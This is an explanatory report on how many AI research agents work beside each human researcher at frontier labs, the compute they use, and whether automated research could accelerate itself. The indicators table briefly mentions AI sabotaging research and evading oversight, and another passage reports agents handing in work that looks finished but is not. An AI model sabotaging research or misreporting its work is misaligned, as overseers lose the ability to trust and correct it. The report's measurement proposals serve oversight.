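# Human and AI researchers in frontier AI labs: how their ratio may shift, and whether automated research can speed itself up

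## How AI research is done and what it uses

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers now share the work with AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research steps (writing code, running tests, analysing results) over many actions with little help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running by one agent.

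When a lab improves its models, it also improves these agents, which can then help with the next round of improvements. How much this loop speeds up research depends on how the lab finds improvements and what resources it uses to find them.

### Training, tokens and inference

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a program applies to an input to compute an output. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, a training program works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the model better at predicting the next token. Tokens are the small units of text, code or images that a model takes in and produces.

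Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. The model trains on examples of good answers. It also trains by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

Inference is running a trained model to produce tokens. A customer's conversation with a chatbot is inference, and so is every step a research agent takes.

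### One improvement, from idea to new model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the hardest documents came late in training. This example follows a typical path through the lab. So far, the idea has required only thought. Someone then writes the code to test it, which involves changing the training program, writing an evaluation (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) that would detect the benefit, and setting up the software to run the comparison.

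The researcher then runs a small-scale test, a training run or evaluation that uses little compute, to check whether the change is likely to work at full size. In this case, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in the order of their documents and compares the scores. If the idea passes, it goes on to larger tests, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. The team repeats the comparison at several sizes to see whether the advantage holds, then extrapolates to the size of the model it means to build. The reliability of this extrapolation is unsettled. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but that experiments using little compute may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

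Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example of this problem. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result, which came from smaller models, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale ones.

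The lab combines a change that passes the larger tests with many others in the full training run, which can take three months or more. Staff monitor the run for bugs and unsafe behaviour. After the run and post-training, the lab has a new model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a workshop that included staff of the frontier companies, that labs often use a new model in their own research before releasing it. Some improvements don't require repeating the full run. For instance, a lab can apply a better post-training method directly to an existing model.

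OpenAI stresses that capabilities advance when all these steps go right together, and that a failure at any one of them can hold up the whole loop. This report therefore distinguishes *researcher speed-up*, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output, from the *pace of progress*, which is how much model capabilities improve per unit of time. Agents that write code in a tenth of the time may greatly raise a researcher's output, but the pace of progress rises only as far as the tests, the long training run and the remaining human decisions allow. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

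### Research labour and experiment compute

Each step on this route uses research labour, experiment compute, or both. *Research labour* is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test research ideas, excluding what is used for the final training run of a product model.

Anthropic divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). OpenAI uses a finer scheme from the research group Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by this scheme and found that every category had grown between January and August 2026, though high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

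Very little AI research consists of grand ideas. According to Anthropic, discoveries as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic takes this as a reason to think that AI agents can do much of the work. Progress also requires a great many experiments, which need chips whether a human or an AI proposes them.

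When agents do research, the labor also requires computing power. A lab pays human researchers salaries to think and uses chips to test their ideas. An agent needs chips to think as well, because its thinking is inference. The computing power that runs trained models is called *inference compute*, and a lab that wants more of it for its agents has to acquire it or divert it from other uses.

### One stock of chips

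That somewhere is the lab's stock of AI chips, the specialised processors that fill its data centres. Analysts measure the stock in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.7 million units for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic, with wide margins of error. Most of these chips can do any of four jobs:

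- run research agents
- test ideas
- carry out final training runs
- serve customers

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its IPO prospectus, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Chips can move readily between uses, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

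How labs divide their spending on compute is only partly public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, including training, and half for inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Most of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual calculations is probably lower than their share of spending.

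According to the most recent figures, from its prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27% of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute among these uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to running agents and how much to testing ideas. That split matters because it shows how a lab weighs more thinking against more testing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it.

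Anthropic says that its customers consistently want more compute than it has, so it could have sold the chip time it uses for research. It also spends more on compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. That leaves about $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries.

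### Better methods and more chips

Models improve through *software progress* and through the use of more chips. Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and methods, with the stock of chips held fixed. Labs have bought or rented a great many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

Software progress has been at least as fast. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability about every 4.5 months. That is a factor of 2^(12/4.5), or a little more than six, per year. If the gains from chips and software multiply, a lab with four times the chips and methods six times as efficient can train a model that would have needed about 25 times its original chips under the old methods.

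In practice, software progress is harder to separate from growth in chips. Some methods, such as the Transformer, give large gains with a lot of training compute but rather small gains with little. More chips also let labs run more experiments, which is how they find better methods. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore come from the growth in chips, and would slow down if that growth stopped.

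Different kinds of software progress affect agents differently. Doubling inference efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of the same agent. Improving training efficiency lets a lab train a more capable model on the chips it has. This gives the lab better agents but not necessarily more of them, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many additional agents a given improvement in capability is equivalent to.

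A lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately, but adding computing hardware usually means waiting for factories and data centres that take years to build. If AI research is to speed itself up within months, it will therefore have to do so mainly through software.

### Good's argument and what it leaves open

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) made the classic case for a runaway loop. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

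Good's argument started with a machine already superior to any human. The loop in today's labs starts earlier, with agents that do part of the work, and describing it requires two separate terms.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this broad sense, while Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The broad sense suits a gradual change better. By that definition the process has begun, since frontier companies use their best models to help build the next ones and each generation takes on more of the tasks. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, so the process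 has not begun in Anthropic's narrower sense.

A *software intelligence explosion* would occur if automated research alone, without more chips, compressed years of AI progress into months or less.

Recursive self-improvement can happen without such an explosion. Suppose agents find improvements that make a lab's software 10% better than human researchers alone would have made it. The improved agents then find a further 5%, the next ones 2.5%, and each later gain is half the size of the last. Every round is recursive self-improvement, but the total gain never gets much past 21%. If each gain were larger than the one before and took no longer to find, growth would accelerate.

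Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the same point with a nuclear reactor. The reaction depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. It dies out if this number is below one and grows if it is above one. The growth rate depends on how far the number exceeds one and how quickly the new neutrons appear. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished an intelligence "fizzle" and a slower "combustion" from an explosion. Good did not address the equivalent number for intelligence when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

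The feedback loop could also run without causing an explosion in progress. Toner and colleagues describe one scenario in which agents automate coding and experiments but the tasks they cannot do limit the overall pace, and another in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. Chan and colleagues add that some steps take time however clever the researcher is, such as a training run that lasts months. They still think an explosion is possible, based on preliminary evidence. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop agreed that it was possible but differed widely on how likely it was.

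Much of that disagreement is about how many agents a lab can run for each human researcher, how much it costs to test the agents' ideas, and whether the resulting gains fade or make each round of improvement come faster than the last.

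## How many agents work beside each human researcher today

A lab can count its human researchers from the payroll, but agents are harder to count because a researcher can start one for ten minutes, run five copies on the same problem, or leave one running overnight. Different published figures therefore measure how long agents run, how many run at once, how many tokens they use, how much of the code they write, or how much of the work they complete with little help.

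These counts differ even for one lab in one month. In October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). That is 45.6 hours, or the equivalent of 1.9 agents running around the clock. At the busiest moment of the day, most researchers had at least four agents running. Below, "agent-to-human ratio" means agent-workdays per workday of a human researcher, unless the text names another count.

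### Hours run

OpenAI's September report gives a runtime ratio of 3.1 to 1 for mid-August, up from below 1 to 1 before June. Its follow-up report of November 18 gives a figure of 5.7. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes this figure as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day and as 11 times the level in May, which implies a May level of about 0.5.

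The figures 0.5, 3.1 and 5.7 aren't directly comparable because they don't all have the same denominator. The August figure divides by workdays of human labour, while the May and October figures divide by calendar days, which include weekends, when agents may run and most people don't work.

At 5.7 agent-workdays a day, a researcher's agents put in 39.9 a week. If the researcher works 40 hours that week, or five eight-hour workdays, the ratio of agent to human work is roughly 8 to 1. If the researcher works 60 hours, as some people at frontier labs may well do, it is roughly 5.3 to 1. The like-for-like increase since mid-August is therefore between roughly 1.7 and 2.6 times, and the October ratio is probably higher than 5.7 to 1. The same conversion gives a ratio of between 0.5 and 0.7 to 1 for May, which fits OpenAI's statement that, until June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

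OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the ratio for scientists alone could be higher or lower. Its usage data cover most but not all agent use, so the published ratios are slightly too low.

Runtime measures activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still logs a full agent-workday. Runtime can also understate research. If OpenAI made its models run twice as fast, the same agents could do the same work in half the hours, and the ratio would fall by half with no loss of research.

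### Copies running at once

Concurrency is the number of agents a researcher has running at the same time. OpenAI measures each researcher's daily peak. Its September figures include subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to handle part of a task.

In the November report, more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents. By mid-October, more than 10% were running at least 16, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Both reports use daily peaks.

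A peak can be brief, so someone who runs four agents for ten minutes and someone who runs four all day both count towards the two thirds. A high peak also doesn't mean that a person is directing a large team, because a single request can reach a concurrency of four if the agent that receives it starts three subagents. Concurrency is more useful for showing how common it has become to work with several agents in parallel, as most researchers at OpenAI now do.

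### Tokens and spending

Token use is a closer measure of the agents' computing than hours are. OpenAI reports it in dollars, at the list prices outside developers pay to use its models. Willison (2026), writing on a software blog, describes OpenAI's chart for the median researcher by agent use. Daily usage rose from near zero in February to about $50 in April, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures from the second report.

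| 2026 | Agent-workdays as published | Per human workday, if people work 40 hours a week | Median daily usage | 90th-percentile daily usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | about 0.5 per calendar day | 0.7 | – | – |
| Mid-August | 3.1 per human workday | 3.1 | $600 | $7,000 |
| September | – | – | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | 5.7 per calendar day | 8.0 | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day would come to $600,000 a year, and $23,000 a day to $5.75 million. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so these sums are a better measure of the volume of use than of its cost to the company.

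Researchers use agents unevenly. In October, the top tenth each used at least $23,000 a day, and the next 40% each used at least $2,400. These groups add at least $2,300 and $960 to the average per researcher, so average usage was at least $3,260 a day, well above the $2,400 median. The 5.7 agent-workdays are also an average. If hours are spread similarly, the typical OpenAI researcher works with fewer agents than this average suggests, and a minority work with many more.

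Another OpenAI publication, *How agents are transforming work*, shows the same skew. The company's coding agent, Codex, produces a little over 85% of the average employee's AI-generated tokens but 99.8% of the company-wide total, because employees who use Codex generate far more tokens than those who don't.

Usage in dollars has also grown faster than hours. Between August and October the median quadrupled and the 90th percentile more than tripled, while runtime rose by a factor of 2.6 at most. Agents may have used more tokens per hour, or researchers may have moved to more expensive models; the published figures can't separate the two. Raw token counts have a similar weakness, since a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens on the same task. The Free Press Journal reports that output for OpenAI's typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and the September report.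 This presumably refers to tokens, since the figure appears in a passage about agent usage and is far too large to be a plausible estimate of the increase in research done.

### Share of code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

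A share of 80% means AI writes four lines for every line a person writes. At 90% it would write nine, and at 95% nineteen. The share can therefore look almost flat as it nears 100%, even while the ratio keeps multiplying.

The bigger problem is that lines of code are a poor measure of research done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

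Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But no one would have spent four years on it, so the fixes benefited Anthropic but didn't save it four years of labour.

The nearest figure for Google is 50% of new code, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) takes from Google's parent company, Alphabet. The figure covers all of Google, most of which does not do AI research, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 80%.

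### Share of work that AI leads

By another of Anthropic's measures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to Infobae, none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, so that large numbers of trivial tasks don't dominate the result. It relies in part on ratings that Claude generates, so any tendency by Claude to misjudge its own role would affect the result.

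Of the published measures, this one best shows how far automation has gone, because it is based on the work rather than on the agents' activity. However, it does not show how many agents work beside each researcher, since a lab could reach 26% with one or with fifty.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its agents' success rate on tasks that researchers delegate to them. In October, the rate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It covers only the work researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure the share of all research that agents do. The rate would also rise if researchers stopped delegating tasks the agents had no chance of completing, even if the agents didn't improve, and the mix of tasks did change during the period OpenAI's figures cover.

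### Why six agent-workdays are not six extra researchers

Suppose a researcher's agents run for a total of 48 hours, or six agent-workdays, in one day. The numbers are invented, but the kinds of work are ordinary.

| What the agents do | Agent-hours | Human work this replaces (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent watches a training run around the clock | 24 | 1 |
| Three agents each write the same evaluation, and the researcher keeps the best | 12 | 4 |
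| One agent analyses the wrong data file, and the researcher throws the result away | 10 | 0 |
| One agent finds out why a program keeps crashing | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 48 | 13 |

The researcher also spends three hours writing instructions and checking results. The net gain is ten hours, so the six agent-workdays add about as much as one and a quarter extra researchers would that day.

The answer could be very different for other tasks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the single debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. At that rate, six agent-workdays would replace 48 human workdays or more. Six agent-workdays spent on analysis that is then discarded replace none, and can take up the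 researcher's time, since TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes hand in work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. Agent-workdays don't convert to human workdays at a fixed rate, and an average would change every time researchers changed what they delegated.

An OpenAI survey offers a rough check. It asked 101 members of the company's research organisation what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If the headcount answer is right, six people with agents can do the work of ten without them. Each person with agents would then do the work of 1.67 people without them, so each researcher's agents would be worth about two thirds of a colleague.

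That estimate is crude because it takes a hypothetical answer at face value and assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. If chips are the team's main constraint, the six who remain also get their colleagues' share, so losing four people reduces output less and the implied value of the agents is lower. But respondents may have compared frontier agents with weaker ones rather than with no agents, in which case two thirds is too low.

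A smaller survey points to a higher value. OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between having its latest internal model and having a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career human engineer. All but one preferred the latest model. The agents were worth more than one engineer to those 27 researchers, but the survey doesn't show how much more.

Neither survey comes close to showing that a ratio of 6 or 8 to 1 gives a lab the equivalent of six or eight times as many researchers. OpenAI's November report treats coding agents as an input to research, along with data, human labour and compute, and the runtime figures can sensibly be read as measuring how much of that input is used. Even the ten hours saved in the example are a speed-up for the researcher, which is different from faster research progress.

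### What other labs publish, and what they could

OpenAI appears to be the only frontier company that has published agent hours per researcher. Anthropic's figures cover code and the share of work that Claude leads, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises the company for releasing less detail than OpenAI. Naam considers Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent to be a chart in the Gemini Argon release that shows how often agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths. The chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend, and it doesn't show how many agents the company runs. There seem to be no comparable public figures for Meta or xAI.

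Agreeing on what to report could fix some of this. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 indicators of research automation and its effects, divided into four groups.

| Type of indicator | What companies or outsiders would track |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; how AI, humans and mixed teams compare on those tasks; whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; falls in the compute needed for a given level of capability |
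| Staff surveys | Reported gains in productivity; use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work at different levels of oversight; incidents in which AI subverts research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of compute among uses; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

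The list does not include the ratio of agents to humans, but several of its indicators would help outsiders estimate it. If a lab disclosed how many researchers it employs and how much of its compute goes to running models internally, an outsider could work out the inference compute per researcher, and from that a rough number of agents. Records of how researchers spend their time would show how many hours they put into directing agents and correcting their work, which the runtime figures leave out.

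Each of these measures has its own ambiguities, and Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. They suggest, for instance, that a falling number of researchers would be a sign of automation, but a lab can automate and recruit at the same time. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring, while its use of agents rose sharply. Compute as a share of research spending should rise if agents take over work from salaried staff, but it would also rise if the lab paid for bigger training runs.

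Chan and colleagues think most of the organisational indicators, namely headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending, are relatively straightforward for companies to track, and that third parties could estimate the first two from public sources. Tracking researchers' time takes more effort and raises privacy concerns. Because some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. OpenAI goes further in one respect and wants labs to be required to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

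For now, companies choose what to disclose. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, found that reporting on the automation of AI research is not systematic. Even OpenAI, which has published the most, switched from human workdays to calendar days between its two reports, so readers can compare its figures for August and October only by guessing how many hours its researchers work.

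## How many agents a lab could run, and how the ratio could change by 2029

In October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays a day. The company has enough chips to run far more agents. Analysts estimate how many by dividing the tokens a lab can generate in a day by the tokens an agent would use in a day of research.

### The supply of tokens

Chan and colleagues made this estimate for OpenAI in September 2026. They put the company's capacity at about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. For a day of research they used results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The division gives

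10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researcher-equivalents. The tokens needed per day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000, a round number used in all the calculations below. The central estimate is then 10,000 agents per human researcher, with a range of 1,000 to 100,000. With 5,000 researchers, the central estimate would still be 4,000 agents each.

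The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, which estimated OpenAI's token supply from both chips and usage. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running models, or 44% of its stock. Those chips could do around 10^25 calculations a day, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate started from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for outside developers gives 20 trillion tokens a day.

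Two different calculations therefore give similar answers, which makes the token supply the more certain of the estimate's two parts. The supply figure is probably too low for late 2026, because Epoch AI assumed a total stock of 1.1 million H100-equivalents and its median estimate for the end of 2025 was already 1.7 million. Larger models would cancel some of that growth because they need more computation per token.

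### How many tokens make a day's work

The number of tokens in a workday is much less certain. The table applies four assumptions to the same 10^13 tokens a day.

| Basis for the workday | Tokens per workday | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 42 million |
| Average RE-Bench run | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks timed with people | 800,000 to 8 million | 1.3 to 12.5 million |
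| An agent generating 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 3.5 million |

The first and third rows use Epoch AI's figures. The first assumes that a token from a model is worth as much as a token of human thought, which is hard to defend for research. The third uses tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on those that take a person an hour. The last row follows from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post that assumes 57.6 million tokens for a 160-hour month.

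The RE-Bench figure measures how much the models generated, whether or not the result matched a day of expert work. METR's tasks are a better guide because they link tokens to the time a person needs, and they imply fewer researchers. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, also implies fewer. It equates half an hour on one H100 with an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, one chip running for 24 hours does six eight-hour days of work, and 480,000 chips do the work of 2.9 million people.

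A few million researcher-equivalents is therefore better supported than 20 million. With 2,000 human researchers, that is still more than 1,000 to 1. A lower ratio requires a different method. Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 calculations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers, or 50 to 1. But that figure depends on how efficiently brains and chips turn calculations into useful work, which nobody knows. Counting the tokens that models use on real tasks doesn't require knowing this.

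### Expert skill at today's running cost

All these figures are for work that models can do. Chan and colleagues also assume that agents with expert-level research skill will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If the agents cost ten times as much, a lab could run 2 million researcher-equivalents instead of 20 million. If they cost a hundred times as much, it could run 200,000, and the ratio of AI to human researchers would be 100 to 1.

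Falling prices give some reason to expect that labs could run more agents. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that it fell five- to tenfold a year on several kinds of benchmark.

These prices are for a fixed level of performance, though, and labs don't hold performance fixed. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models. At OpenAI, the cost of an agent-workday also rose considerably within two months. In August, the median researcher's $600 a day, divided by 3.1 agent-workdays, came to about $190 each. In October, $2,400 divided by 5.7 came to about $420. Depending on how many hours people work, converting the October ratio to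 human workdays gives $300 to $450, which is still well above the August figure.

Both sums divide a median researcher's spending by what is probably an average number of agent-workdays. Average spending was at least $3,260 a day in October, which would make the cost at least $570 per agent-workday. The sums below use $420, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Why the measured ratio is so much lower

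At 5.7 to 1, 2,000 researchers would use 11,400 agent-workdays a day. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is about 1,750 times as large.

Heavier use per agent explains much of the gap. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a day's work of 500,000 tokens costs $5. OpenAI's agents used about $420 worth of tokens at list prices, 84 times as much. They read long files and test results as well as writing, run for hours without a break, and may use models that cost more per token than GPT-5 did. Token use has also grown quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

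The remaining factor is about 21, so on these rough numbers research agents use about 5% of the capacity that Chan and colleagues counted. Most of the rest serves customers. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Giving all its inference chips to research would therefore mean giving up its business.

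A lab could still give agents more than 5%, but human attention limits how many it can use well. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting the whole company and not only its researchers. In interactive sessions, however, agents sat idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Without the waiting, agents could do five times as much work in each session.

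Outside the labs, too, most agents seem to depend on someone being at work. Ramp, a corporate card company, compared the days on which businesses used AI with the days on which they spent money. Sunday's share of the week's AI tokens fell from 9.8% in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.3% a year later, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents were increasingly working alone, Sunday's share of tokens should have risen. Ramp's customers are ordinary businesses, so the result is weak evidence about the most automated research teams.

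By June, OpenAI's heaviest users, the top 1% of those active each day, regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day, or 7.5 agent-workdays. Four months later, the average researcher was close to that level.

More agents also propose more ideas, and testing those ideas takes chips. A lab that moved all its experiment compute to running agents would have none left to test what they propose.

### Extending the 2026 trend

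OpenAI's published ratio rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 about two months later, in October. At that rate, it doubles every 2.3 months. If that growth continued for another 14 months, to the end of 2027, the ratio would double about six times and reach roughly 400 to 1. If it continued to the end of 2029, the ratio would pass 600,000 to 1.

This illustrates what the growth rate implies, but that rate is uncertain. The two published figures have different kinds of day as their denominators. The table shows that small corrections to the starting numbers make an enormous difference after 14 months. Its costs assume $420 per agent-workday and 2,000 researchers.

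| Growth assumed | Doubling time | Ratio at end of 2027 | Cost per day at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October, as published | 2.3 months | 400 to 1 | $340 million |
| The same, if people work 60 hours a week | 2.6 months | 230 to 1 | $200 million |
| The same, if people work 40 hours a week | 1.5 months | 6,000 to 1 | $5 billion |
| May to October, both per calendar day | 1.4 months | 4,700 to 1 | $3.9 billion |
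| A slower trend | 6 months | 29 to 1 | $24 million |
| A much slower trend | 12 months | 13 to 1 | $11 million |

The comparison between May and October uses the same denominator throughout and covers the longest period, so it is statistically the best of the four measured trends. But it is one of the least believable as a forecast, because it starts when most researchers had only begun to use agents heavily.

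Spending has grown faster still. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to researchers' usage at list prices. Fourteen more monthly doublings would raise the median researcher's spending from $2,400 to $39 million a day, so growth has to slow well before the end of 2027. Growth has also been uneven. In the chart Willison describes, median spending was flat from June into July, then quadrupled by late August. A trend fitted in July would have projected much slower growth than one fitted in late August, which would have extrapolated the jump.

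### What 400 agents per researcher would cost

At 400 to 1, 2,000 researchers would use 800,000 agent-workdays a day. At $420 each, that would cost $336 million a day, or about $123 billion a year. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites the Financial Times.

List prices overstate what a lab pays to run its own models. According to Anthropic's accounts, the company spent at most $2.4 billion on computing for customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, so each dollar of sales required at most 15 cents of computing. If the same ratio holds for OpenAI, the agents would cost about $50 million a day to run, or $18 billion a year.

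That is a lot of money, but a frontier lab could afford it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

An agent's cost to the lab depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. If customers would buy every token the lab can generate, each agent costs it the full list price in lost sales, but if demand is weak, the cost is closer to 15% of that. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, but business spending on tokens through Ramp grew just 1.5% across August and September, even as the number of tokens rose. If demand stays flat, spare chips will make research agents cheaper for the labs.

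Cheaper inference would change the cost more. If prices fell 13-fold a year for 14 months, $336 million a day would drop to about $17 million, or to about $52 million if they fell fivefold a year. But a lab gets those savings only if it keeps running agents of the same ability in the same way, which OpenAI did not do between August and October.

OpenAI has announced smaller savings. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, and other software changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, generated 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with, and OpenAI plans to begin using it by the end of 2026. Even if all three gains multiplied, OpenAI would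 get less than three times as much from the same resources.

Chips are a tighter limit than money. Reaching 400 to 1 takes a 70-fold increase in agent-workdays. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, which is a 3.6-fold increase over 14 months. Unless agents need less compute, the remaining 20-fold increase has to come from giving them a larger share of the chips. They now use roughly 5% of OpenAI's inference capacity, so 20 times that share would be all of it. The published trend could therefore last until about the end of 2027 only if OpenAI stopped serving customers, moved chips away from experiments, or made its agents run on much less compute.

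### What the labs have said they will build

OpenAI has the most specific plans. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to AI Productivity.

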